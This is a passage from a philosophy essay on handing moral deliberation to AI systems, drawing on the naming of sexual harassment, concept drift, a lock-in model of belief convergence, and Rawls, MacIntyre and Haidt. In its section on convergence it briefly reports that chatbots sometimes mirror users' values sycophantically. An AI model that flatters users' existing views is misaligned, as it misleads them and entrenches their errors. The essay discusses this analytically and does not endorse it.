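The model is about commitment, not deliberation. Its moral agent lacks the option to defect and doesn't weigh reasons. Cooperators become rarer, but individual cooperators keep their preferences, so nobody in the model loses a skill. Ao and Wu compare the agent to older devices such as a bond that a trader forfeits for breaking a contract. If managers could post such bonds individually, the same decline in cooperators could happen without AI, however much the managers deliberated.

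## Deliberation as the source of new moral concepts and norms

The hospital managers in Ao and Wu's model choose between two predefined options, declaring their spare ventilators or hiding them. Anyone who asks a machine whether an act is cruel or unfair also uses a word that earlier people made. But people sometimes suffer a wrong that has no name yet. If they find the name by talking to one another, deliberation produces moral concepts as well as applying them, and a community that left its deliberation to machines might stop producing new ones.

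### How sexual harassment got its name

Carmita Wood worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She started using the stairs, developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer and finally resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She couldn't find words for what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the state denied her claim. The journalist Susan Brownmiller tells the story in her memoir *In Our Time* (1999).

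Wood went for help to Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. Farley's students had been talking in class about jobs they had held, and had found that they had all left or lost one after refusing a man they worked with. In 1975 eight women sat down to make posters for a public meeting on the subject and had to decide what to call it. They tried "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but they wanted a phrase that covered subtle behaviour as well as blatant. Someone suggested "harassment", and they agreed at once. (Mary Rowe, an administrator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was using the phrase at about the same time.)

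Others disputed that the phrase named a wrong. That same year a federal judge in Arizona dismissed two women's complaint about their supervisor, whose conduct he called "nothing more than a personal proclivity, peculiarity or mannerism". The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979) that such conduct was sex discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the same position in its 1980 guidelines, and in 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that a hostile workplace can be discriminatory even if the victim loses no pay.

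The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to illustrate "hermeneutical injustice", in which people can't make sense of their own experience, or get others to understand it, because their society lacks a concept for it. Men already had words for what happened to Wood, such as "flirting", but those words made her complaint sound petty.

If Wood could have consulted a chatbot trained on everything in print by 1974, it might well have helped her word a polite refusal, because most of its training text on the subject would have been about office romance and how a sensible woman discourages a pass. A thousand other women might have got the same help without hearing about one another.

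The company that ran the chatbot would have been better placed to notice. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses language models to extract features from hundreds of thousands of conversations and group similar features, without anyone reading the conversations. A tool like that might have shown in 1974 that many women were leaving their jobs after trouble with a man at work. But to protect privacy, the researchers discard features that appear in only one or a few conversations, and a new moral complaint may start with only a few people. The tool would also have had to label the remaining features in the language of 1974, so it could easily have filed Wood's conversation under workplace romance.

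The chatbot could have contributed more when the women needed a name. A language model can produce fifty phrases in a few seconds, and "sexual" and "harassment" were both old words. It might also have helped with the legal argument. In 1971 a federal appeals court had accepted that letting a workplace become hostile to an ethnic group could count as discrimination, and a chatbot that knew the case might have noticed that the same reasoning could protect women. But the women at Cornell had turned down three reasonable phrases because they didn't fit what had happened to them, and the chatbot would have had to ask them whether a phrase fitted. Some women also had to sue their employers, at a time when judges were likely to dismiss the case. According to Anderson's account of abolition, freed people in Jamaica had likewise fought over what "freedom" meant.

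Some moral concepts come largely from one person. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" largely on his own, in his 1944 book. Perhaps a machine could also come up with such a concept. But Lemkin then spent years persuading diplomats to use the word, and it became part of a norm when the United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948.

In *Urteile selbst*, Maiwald (2026) holds that resistance to oppression begins when people reflect critically on their own experience, and asks what will happen to such struggles if people outsource their judgement to AI systems. Wood's case supports his claim about how resistance begins. The answer to his question depends on what the chatbot replaces. Wood had been too ashamed to tell the official what had happened, and she might have found it easier to tell a chatbot first. That would have helped if it had led her to Farley, but if it had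 made her feel well enough to leave the matter there, the women at Cornell would have had one fewer case to compare.

### When machines do much of the talking

Machines could also change the concepts people already have. Some of these are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a teacher cruel is describing how she treats her pupils (roughly, she makes them suffer needlessly) and condemning it. No list of behaviours settles exactly what counts as cruel. Children learn to use the word by hearing others apply it and trying it out themselves, while adults correct them.

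On a view that owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, everyday use helps to determine what a word means. What "cruel" applies to depends on how competent speakers use it, including the corrections they accept from one another. If machines come to write most of what people read about teachers, parents and quarrels, machine usage may do much to determine the word's meaning, and "cruel" may come to apply to different things. This could happen without anyone noticing, since the dictionary definition could stay the same.

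The change could go in several directions. A model trained to avoid giving offence might reserve "cruel" for extreme cases and call a humiliating teacher "strict". A model prone to strong language might call her cruel for setting homework. A model trained on older text might keep using the word in its older sense when people would otherwise have extended it. Many British parents once considered caning ordinary discipline, but by 1986, when Parliament voted to end it in state schools, many people had come to call it cruel.

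There is some evidence that people pick up vocabulary from machines. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that speakers in academic YouTube videos said "delve" more often after the release of ChatGPT, which overuses the word. This change in style is very different from a change in what people find cruel.

Sparrow and Flenady would object that a machine doesn't use words in the relevant sense, because it can't assert anything. But people repeat what they read. If a chatbot describes a woman's brother as "controlling" and she repeats this to her mother, she is using the word in that sense, even if the chatbot wasn't.

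A realist can accept all of this and still deny that it affects what moral words refer to. Prospectors who call iron pyrites gold are mistaken even if everyone in their camp agrees with them, because "gold" refers to a metal whose nature doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. Similarly, if "cruel" refers to a real feature of actions, caning was cruel before most people said so, and a machine that taught everyone to call it strict rather than cruel would spread a mistake.

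The reply works well for gold, because its atomic number settles disputed cases. It is less clear what would settle whether a sarcastic teacher is cruel if everyone's judgement about her changed. A realist who thinks some feature does settle it needs to explain how the word "cruel" came to refer to that feature and why it continues to do so.

Reference can also shift by accident. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once seems to have named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, which it now refers to, although nobody decided to change it. If "cruel" drifted in the same way, people might eventually say something true when they said "Caning isn't cruel," because the word would refer to something else. The moral facts about caning would be the same, as the realist claims, but people would no longer have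 a word for one of them.

### Choosing which concepts to live by

Shamik Dasgupta, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that even if moral facts existed and people could know them, those facts wouldn't settle which moral concepts people should live by. In his view, people have to decide that, because there is no answer for them to discover.

An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose it is wrong for doctors to take an unconscious patient's ventilator and give it to a friend of theirs, even if the patient dies without finding out. People in one town organise their lives around what is wrong. People in another use a different concept, wrong-two, which applies to whatever is wrong unless the victim never learns of it. The people in both towns can agree on every fact, including that what the doctors did was wrong but not wrong-two. They disagree about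 which to teach their children to avoid and feel ashamed of. People in the first town may be correct when they say that it is wrong to live by wrong-two, but people in the second can reply, equally correctly, that it isn't wrong-two. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund examines standoffs of this kind and how hard it is to describe what the two sides disagree about.

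Dasgupta writes about how people should treat AI systems, so applying his argument to delegation extends it. Suppose a machine knew every moral fact. It could tell a town which acts are wrong, which are wrong-two, and what living by either concept would be like. If Dasgupta is right, it would then have no further facts to report. If the town asked it which concept to live by and adopted the answer, the machine would be choosing for the town, and its knowledge of moral facts would not qualify it to do so. Even for a realist, then, deliberation about which concept to live by would be unlike a thermometer, because there would be no fact for it to detect.

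Realists can answer that one of the concepts is privileged, perhaps because people have reason to avoid what is wrong but not what is merely wrong-two. But the people in the second town might say that they care about "reasons-two", and the realist would then have to explain why reasons matter more without relying on the concepts in dispute. Many realists would object, with some merit, that this demand is unfair because nobody can justify anything without using some concepts. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be rash to rest a case against delegation on Dasgupta's argument alone.

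Even if people have to decide which moral concepts to live by, they don't necessarily have to decide together. Most people grew up with their moral concepts rather than choosing them. A town could also leave the choice to a machine, a priest or a lottery. Dasgupta's argument would remove only one reason to pick the machine, namely that it would give the right answer.

### How technology has changed moral concepts before

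People have changed their moral concepts in response to new technology without delegating any moral decisions to it. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) builds on John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's 2023 taxonomy, which divides the effects of technology on moral beliefs and practices into decisional, relational and perceptual. Decisional effects change people's options or the drawbacks of those options. Reliable contraception, for example, made sex outside marriage much less risky, and many societies came to disapprove of it less. Relational effects change whom people deal with and what they expect of one another. For example, someone with a mobile phone has to explain why she didn't answer it. Perceptual effects change how people see a situation. Ultrasound let expectant parents see a fetus on a screen, and some began to think of it as a separate patient.

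*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that concepts shape these effects, and one of its examples is brain death. Ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Removing that heart for a transplant might save someone else's life, but it would kill the patient unless the patient was already dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. The paper calls this second-order mediation because the concept shapes the moral effect of a change that the technology has already made.

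The case also gives some support to Dasgupta. The doctors could agree on everything happening in a patient's heart and brain and still have to decide what to count as death. An AI system might have saved them some time on the physiology, and it could have proposed the new criterion, but a country that adopted that criterion would still have been deciding which bodies to treat as people.

Technology can change morality in different ways. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Steinert and colleagues identify several mechanisms and some general patterns in four historical episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a noteworthy part.

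Chatbots could have all three kinds of effect. They let people get a moral verdict with a minute's typing. They also influence how people see their quarrels, since an employee may feel differently about her manager if a chatbot describes him as "setting boundaries" rather than "retaliating". Their relational effect may matter most for new concepts, because people can take their troubles to a chatbot instead of to one another. Farley's students found out what they had in common because they told one another about their jobs.

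### Whether moral views will converge

If millions of people take their troubles to the same few models, their moral views may become more alike. Some arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the residents of a town each rate how wrong it is to eat meat on a scale from 0 to 100. The variance of their ratings, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 400, so a typical resident is about 20 points from the mean. Every month they all consult a chatbot that gives the mean as its answer, and each of them moves a fraction w of the way towards it. Everyone's distance from the mean is then 1 − w times what it was, so:

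new variance = (1 − w)² × old variance

If w is 0.2, each round leaves 64% of the variance. Five rounds leave 0.64⁵, or about 11%, so the variance falls from 400 to 43 and a typical resident is less than 7 points from the mean. The residents agree much more than they did, but the mean hasn't moved, so their average view is no closer to the truth about meat.

The same thing would happen if the residents talked only to one another and drifted towards the local average. A shared model has a greater effect because it reaches more people. Suppose half of a country's variance in moral views is between towns and half is within them. Five rounds of talk inside each town would leave about 55% of the original variance, because the differences between towns would remain. Five rounds with a single model that gave everyone the national average would leave 11%.

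The example leaves out most of what keeps people different. People have new experiences, and if these add variance each round equal to a tenth of the original, total variance settles at about 28% of its original level. Some people ignore chatbots or react against them, and developers could build models that answer differently in different communities, as Leibo and colleagues recommend. A scale from 0 to 100 also cannot represent a new concept such as sexual harassment, which nobody in 1974 could have arrived at by disapproving of flirting slightly more or less.

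*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which people keep having new experiences. A group of N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, and in each round they all get a new but imprecise observation of it. The people tell the system their beliefs, the system reports a combined estimate, and the people revise their beliefs in response. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The system then learns from their confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

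Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely fails to converge on the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below the threshold, the group almost surely reaches the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, and new observations eventually correct the group's beliefs. With weights of 0.2, the product is 4. In simulations above the threshold, the group became more and more certain of something false, which Qiu and colleagues call lock-in. A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily exceed the threshold because, as they point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with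 five friends.

In the model, people never talk to one another, and the quantity has a true value that all of them can observe. A realist may think that moral questions also have true answers, but it is much harder to say what would count as observing one. A pragmatist might say that people observe something like a true answer when they suffer under a rule. On that reading, the model describes a community whose members keep having bad experiences of a rule but give those experiences less and less weight, because the chatbot keeps telling them that everyone approves of the rule.

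Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulations covered four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every topic, the simulated people ended up with similar opinions near one end of the range. But because one model played everyone, the result may reflect how that model revises opinions more than how people do.

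Their evidence about real people comes from a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of the concepts in users' messages that were most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which is what a feedback loop might produce if each version had learned from more recent users. In a separate analysis of the most active users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

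Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. People may have learned what the chatbot was good for and stopped asking it about other topics, such as religion, which they may now discuss more with other people.

Chatbots may also repeat users' own values back to them, which could slow convergence. Huang and colleagues studied 308,210 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, after filtering out those that were mostly factual, and had Claude label the values each side expressed. The same value appeared on both sides 20.1% of the time when Claude supported the user's values, 15.3% when it reframed them, and 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%.

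If a man who talks about tradition gets advice about tradition, and his daughter gets advice about authenticity because she brought it up, neither moves towards the average, and each may become surer of what they already thought. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personalised models only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. However, the labels in Huang and colleagues' study don't record whether the user or Claude mentioned a value first. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of the study, adds that mirroring is sometimes appropriate and sometimes sycophantic, and that the results don't show which is which.

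A chatbot can mirror only what a user manages to express. Wood told the official that her reasons were personal. If she had told a chatbot the same thing, it might have replied with kind words about privacy.

### Whether machines could widen moral imagination

People who coin moral words learned to speak from earlier usage, so a system trained on earlier usage is not necessarily limited to repeating it. Lemkin made "genocide" from a Greek word for a race or tribe and a Latin ending for killing, and a language model can also combine old parts.

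Machines could also introduce people to concepts that others already have. Suppose a resident objects to a plan to pump water from the local river but can't say who would be harmed. A chatbot might tell her about *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori concept of guardianship that includes people's responsibilities to the land and water around them. She might decide that it doesn't fit her case, or that it is what she had been trying to say. Few people in her town would have known the word, so without the chatbot she might have objected at the public meeting on other grounds, such as property prices.

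Chatbots could also help people find one another. With users' permission, a chatbot could tell a woman in Wood's position that forty other women had described something similar, and offer to put her in touch with them. This would do some of what Farley's class did, for women who had no such class. The developers would have to want this, and an employer who supplied the chatbot to its staff might not want it.

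In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4 and some without. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. If the same is true of moral thinking, chatbots could give most people more ideas than they would have had alone and still leave a society with fewer ideas overall. But writers who compete for readers have a reason to be original, and it is hard to say whether people with a grievance would be more or less inclined than such writers to accept the first phrase a machine offers.

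Suppose an AI system at the machine hospital reads ten years of letters from bereaved relatives and notices that many describe arriving to find an empty bed. Their accounts don't fit any of the hospital's categories of complaint, so the system proposes a name for what happened to them. The managers could add the name to their database and train staff to avoid what it covers. That might do a lot of good, but it wouldn't give the relatives a new way to say what was done to them. If the managers showed the name to the relatives instead, some might say it was exactly right, and others that it missed the worst part, which was that a nurse had told them there was no need to hurry.

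## Whether deliberation is part of what morality is

Suppose the managers never show the relatives that name. The AI system reads the letters, names the wrong, rewrites the rules, assigns the ventilators and sends the apologies, and nobody considers whether it has done any of this well. Schools, courts and families across the town work in the same way. The residents treat one another at least as well as people elsewhere do, but it is tempting to say that they have good behaviour without morality. The argument for saying so runs:

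1. Morality is a practice, something that people do together.
2. Deliberating together is one of the activities that make it the practice it is.
3. Full automation would remove that activity.
4. So what remained would not be morality, or would be a different morality.

Building a more accurate machine would not answer this argument, because none of its four premises is about accuracy. The premises are not about moral truth either, so a moral realist can accept them all.

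The third premise describes an extreme case, since a town still deliberates if it argues every two years about whether to keep its system, or if most people defer to the machine but a few dispute its verdicts. The second premise is harder to defend. Deliberation could be common and valuable in moral life without being part of what makes it moral, just as singing is common at football matches but isn't part of football.

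### Acts that need a practice

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) defines a practice as an activity, such as a game, a trial or a parliament, whose rules set up offices, moves, penalties and defences. Like Searle's constitutive rules, these rules make new acts possible, such as stealing a base in baseball. Rawls thinks promising is such an act. The doctor could give the woman his word only because they both already understood what giving one's word involves. Without that understanding, he could have predicted that he would ring her, but he couldn't have promised to.

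Rawls also imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets officials secretly frame an innocent man during a wave of crime if they think this will benefit society. To the public it looks like punishment, with a trial, a sentence and a man in a cell. But citizens who knew about the institution could never tell whether a convict was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they would be next. Someone who accepts the constitutive argument could make a similar point about the automated town. It has rules, verdicts and apologies, but a visitor who learned how the town produces them might decide that they were no longer the same things.

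It is hard to find a rule of morality that requires people to deliberate. By contrast, guilt is explicitly part of the definition of punishment in legal rules. Rawls admits that nobody has codified the rules of promising and that people disagree about which excuses those rules allow. Perhaps people settle such rules partly by arguing, as the doctor and the woman did about the nurse, but a machine could also settle them, and more quickly.

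He also distinguishes the role of a player from that of a reformer. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball. He can argue that every batter should have four, but then he is proposing a change to the game rather than playing it. A hospital could similarly automate the application of its rules and leave people to criticise them. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't help the constitutive argument, because baseball could continue for a century without reformers.

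In his last footnote, Rawls doubts that his account covers much of morality, writing that "relatively few actions of the moral life are defined by practices". A dying woman can ask a doctor what is wrong with her, and the doctor can tell her, without any rule about it. Someone can also pull a child out of a river without any rules. The account suits promises, punishments and perhaps apologies, but leaves out much kindness and cruelty.

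### Goods that people get only by taking part

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who wants sweets and has no interest in the game. He gives the child sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child cares only about the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once the child enjoys the analysis and the competition, he would only be cheating himself. Sweets, money and prestige are external goods of chess, because people can get them in other ways. The skill and imagination that chess develops are internal goods, which people can get only from chess or a game very like it.

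On this account, a practice has standards of excellence as well as rules. In the definition that Ratti (2025) quotes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, people who try to meet those standards also extend their ideas of what the practice is for. So two people who relay the moves of two computers get none of the internal goods of chess. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, similarly argues that students who use generative AI uncritically may still get a degree but miss out on the judgement that doing the work would have developed.

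Moral deliberation plausibly has internal goods too. When the woman and the doctor argued about the missed call, each had to take the other's view of it seriously, and probably no other activity would have given them that good. MacIntyre adds that people with no experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. If he is right, people who grew up in the automated town could not tell whether they had lost anything, so their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

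But a practice can lose its internal goods without ceasing to exist. The child who cheats misses the point of chess, but the game survives. MacIntyre also uses practices to explain what virtues are, so treating the whole of morality as one practice alongside chess and portrait painting stretches his idea. And the external goods of morality, such as patients surviving and neighbours being able to trust one another, matter much more than external goods of chess like the child's sweets.

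Whether a machine removes deliberation depends on where people use it. Ratti argues that an AI system's effects on a practice are difficult to predict from the system alone. He describes an American system for predicting health risks that treated past spending on a patient as a sign of how ill the patient was. Sick people with poor access to care had cost less, so the system rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients. Researchers discovered this by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. A hospital that regularly made such checks might deliberate more after buying the system than before, whereas in the automated town nobody would have the job of checking.

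### What delegation changes on each view of moral truth

For a *realist*, torture is as wrong in the automated town as anywhere else, even if the town has no moral practice. Some particular moral truths would change with the facts. If nobody in the town made promises any more, for example, nobody would do wrong by breaking one, but it would still be true that people ought to keep any promises they make. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, compare a realist's ideal adviser to a "moral microscope" that reveals moral facts people can't see unaided. They also think realism is the riskier assumption for engineers, who would be building a machine to detect moral facts without a reliable way to discover what those facts are. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, adds that realists have reason to trust a machine that reasons about morality far better than people do, even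 if its goals seem alien, and that realism offers little help to anyone who decides not to trust the machine.

*Kantian constructivists* hold that moral truths follow from what a rational agent could will as a law for everyone. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard notes that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She argues that obligations come from the laws people can endorse on such reflection. Consulting a machine doesn't change what a rational agent could will, so the basic moral truths stay the same. But someone who does the right thing only because a machine said so has not given herself the law, and for a Kantian that is an essential loss. This supports a slightly different premise from the one in the argument, since even a hermit could do the reflecting Kantians require. Korsgaard also thinks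 some obligations come from roles people identify with, such as being a doctor or a friend. If doctors came to see themselves as operators of a system, they might lose some of a doctor's obligations, though not those they have as human beings.

The philosopher David Copp has a *society-centred* theory, which he considers a form of realism. He thinks the point of morality is to let people who live together get along, cooperate and meet their needs. *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* explains that an act is wrong in a society if it breaks the code that would best serve that society's needs and non-moral values. Wrongness is therefore relative to a society, much as weight is relative to a gravitational field. The code applies even if nobody has chosen it. It might permit birth control in a society whose members all firmly reject it, and they would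 then be mistaken.

On this view, a machine could look for the best code, and deferring to the machine needn't be a problem. According to a review of *Morality in a Natural World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Copp thinks ordinary people can have moral knowledge largely by accepting what their society teaches, because societies with truer moral beliefs tend to cope better and thrive. A new chatbot hasn't been tested in this way, although it has learned from the writings of societies that have.

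For Copp, however, a moral code helps a society only if people subscribe to it, which includes feeling inhibited from breaking it and guilty if they do. If full automation made theft impossible and nobody had any feelings about theft, the society would be free of theft but would have no moral code against it. On Copp's view, delegation could also change moral truth indirectly, by changing what a society needs. People who are good at judging exceptions might do best with the rule "don't lie unless the truth would do serious harm". If they lost that skill, "don't lie" might serve them better, and some lies that used to be permissible would become wrong.

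For *expressivists*, a moral judgement expresses an attitude. Klincewicz and Frank compare an adviser designed on expressivist assumptions to an "automated food critic", and say it is unclear why anyone should build one if right and wrong depend on people's own attitudes. Similarly, someone who repeats a machine's verdict without sharing the attitude is like a man who calls a soup delicious because a critic did, without having tasted it. Even so, delegation need not change what is wrong. Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, points out that people who disapprove of kicking dogs also disapprove of it in imaginary worlds where everyone enjoys it. If a machine taught everyone to approve of cruelty, he could still call cruelty wrong, to express his disapproval of the change.

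For *relativists*, moral truth does change if a machine's verdicts become a society's standards. But automation might change it less than deference would, because people who defer adopt the verdicts as their own, while people in an automated town may have no opinion about them. It is then unclear whether the town's standards are the ones its machines enforce or the ones its residents last held. Lu adds that relativists often excuse people from other cultures because anyone with the same upbringing would have judged the same way. Nobody can imagine being brought up as a superintelligent machine, so relativists can record a disagreement with one but can't excuse it for that reason.

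The table lists what each degree of delegation could change on each view.

| View | Advice | Deference | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Conclusions | Conclusions and practice | Conclusions and practice |
| **Kantian constructivism** | Conclusions | Conclusions; practice, with an essential loss; possibly some duties tied to roles | As for deference |
| **Copp's society-centred view** | Conclusions | Conclusions and practice; truth only if the society's needs or values change | As for deference, with an essential loss of practice if people no longer take the code to heart |
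| **Expressivism** | Conclusions | Conclusions; practice, with an essential loss if people repeat verdicts without the attitude | Conclusions; practice, with an essential loss if nobody has the attitudes |
| **Relativism** | Conclusions; truth if enough people change their standards | Conclusions, practice and truth | Conclusions and practice; truth only if the machine's standards become the society's |

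On Copp's view, a society's needs and values make moral claims true. On the relativist's view, its standards do, however people came to hold them. So even on these views, where moral truth could change, deliberation doesn't make moral claims true. It would be part of moral truth only if, as Habermas sometimes holds, a norm is valid partly because people have actually argued about it and agreed.

### Judging first and reasoning afterwards

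People may deliberate much less than the constitutive argument assumes. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) tells a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who make love once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They suggest that the pair will get hurt, though the story rules this out. Many eventually say that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is.

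In an earlier study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, Haidt asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dog after it had died. How much an act would bother people predicted their judgements better than whether they thought it had hurt anyone. Haidt concludes that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions. People reason afterwards if somebody asks them to, and then they behave like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. If he is right, it seems strange to say that deliberation makes morality what it is.

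Haidt's evidence is weaker than the story of Julie and Mark makes it seem. He acknowledges that much of it comes from outside the study of moral judgement and that he is proposing a plausible alternative, not an established fact. Edward Royzman and colleagues re-examined the story in 2015 and found that many people didn't believe the affair would be harmless, so they had a reason for their judgement. In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) argues that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgement, and that some automatic judgements may result from earlier reasoning. For example, a nurse who now objects to a ward rule without thinking may have argued about it for years.

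Even if Haidt is right, his view fits the claim that deliberating *together* matters. His model is social, and he proposes studying moral judgement as something that happens between people. They seldom reason their way out of their own intuitions, but they do change one another's by argument and example. The people in his model are trying to win, which may not sound much like weighing reasons, but two lawyers who want to win can still give a jury what it needs to decide. Someone who quarrels with her sister and consults a chatbot that agrees with her hears the case for only one side.

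An activity can also be part of a practice without happening often. Criminal trials are rare in the United States, where most convictions follow guilty pleas. Abolishing trials would still profoundly change the justice system, even for people who plead guilty, because they could no longer choose a trial instead. Deliberation may have a similar place in morality if people mostly judge by intuition but can stop and argue when someone objects. This reply shows how deliberation could be essential despite being rare, but not that it is essential.

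### Origins and changes

Kitcher may be right that ethics began when small bands of people discussed rules, but how a practice began doesn't determine what it has to be. Money once consisted largely of precious metal, yet people have good reason to call their bank balances money. Perhaps people can likewise do without moral discussion once they have something better.

The best reply is to leave out the origins of deliberation and say what it does now. Numbers in a bank account are money because people can still buy things with them. If the purpose of morality is to coordinate behaviour and protect people, the machines in the automated town may serve it well. But if part of its purpose is to let people make demands on one another and answer them, as Darwall's account suggests, the machines can't do that part for them. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that morality has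 this second purpose. Someone who thinks its whole purpose is to protect people will see the change as progress.

Practices can also survive large changes. Doctors gave up bloodletting and the theory of the four humours, and we still call what they do medicine. British voters declared their choices in public until 1872, when Parliament introduced the secret ballot. John Stuart Mill had opposed it because he thought voters should answer to the public for how they voted. People who agreed with him could have said that secrecy removed something essential, but hardly anyone now doubts that a vote by secret ballot is an election.

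A defender of the constitutive argument can point out that the people taking part in these practices changed them. Doctors gave up bloodletting because other doctors counted the patients who died, and members of Parliament argued about the ballot for decades. In MacIntyre's terms, the participants extended their own idea of what the practice was for. If the automated town's rules change because a company releases a new version of its model, the residents have not revised their morality in this way. This difference counts more clearly against sudden replacement than against gradual delegation. If people chose each step for good reasons, as Thomas Smith's doctor did whenever she deferred to a better machine, the last step might leave nobody deliberating without any moment at which morality ended.

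The argument concludes that the town has no morality or a different one, and the "or" also makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Almost any large change in moral practice produces a "different morality" in some sense, so that claim is easy to establish and not very alarming. It would be alarming if the town had no morality, but its residents might still love their children, feel ashamed of hurting them and go without things for their sake. It would be hard to say that they had no morality just because they no longer argued about it.

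### Chess after the engines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Today a phone can beat any human player, but chess is more popular than ever, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. People could similarly keep deliberating alongside machines that were better at it, in which case the third premise would never come true.

Machines might even deliberate better than people. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, which won at chess largely by searching through vast numbers of moves, with AlphaGo, which beat top Go players with strategies that were new to them. Professionals began to study and adopt its moves. A machine might likewise identify a moral consideration that nobody had raised, which people could then debate and adopt. But Go players can test an unfamiliar move by playing it out and seeing who wins, and people can't test a moral consideration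 that way.

The comparison is also discouraging in some ways. Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and said that nobody could defeat AI. Chess remains a contest between humans partly because engines are banned during games. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, generally allows them, and the best players now draw almost every game. Presumably people who wanted to protect moral deliberation would also need rules about when not to use the machine. The hospital committee, for example, might agree to discuss a case before reading the system's verdict.

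Chess is also easier to protect because a bad move hurts only the player who makes it. If a committee insists on judging for itself and gets a ventilator case wrong, a patient dies. The members could discuss the case and then do whatever the machine recommends. They might learn a lot from the discussion, as students do when they prove a known theorem, but they would not be deciding the case.

The comparison works best for questions where a worse answer does little harm, or where several answers are reasonable, such as the choice between a lottery and first come, first served. People could keep real authority over those questions with little loss. Where a machine is clearly better and lives are at stake, they would have to decide how many additional deaths to accept in order to deliberate for themselves, and few people would accept any.

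### Rabbis, casuists and muftis

People handed moral questions to authorities long before they had computers. From roughly the seventh century to the eleventh, Jewish communities as far away as Spain sent questions to the heads of the academies in Babylonia, who sent back written rulings. Rabbis still write these rulings, called *responsa*, on business ethics and medicine as well as ritual. A scholar who disagreed could write his own ruling, and because the longer responsa included the author's reasoning, he could argue against it.

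The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, has a story about an infallible adviser. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a certain oven can become ritually impure, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. This comes close to the constitutive view, because the rabbis don't doubt the voice's accuracy but deny that it has any authority over the ruling. Their position is harder to accept when the question is about murder rather than ovens, because most people would then want to know the voice's answer.

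Rabbis could also have to pay for their mistakes. Rabbi Tarfon once ruled that a cow without a womb was unfit to eat, and its owner fed it to the dogs. Other sages then heard from a physician that farmers in Alexandria removed the womb of every cow they exported, and they declared such cows fit. Tarfon expected to lose his donkey compensating the owner, but Rabbi Akiva told him that a recognised expert didn't have to pay. People who followed a mistaken ruling were not always excused either. In early rabbinic law, someone who sinned because of the high court's mistaken ruling could be exempt from the usual offering, but a scholar who had noticed the mistake and acted on the ruling anyway was not.

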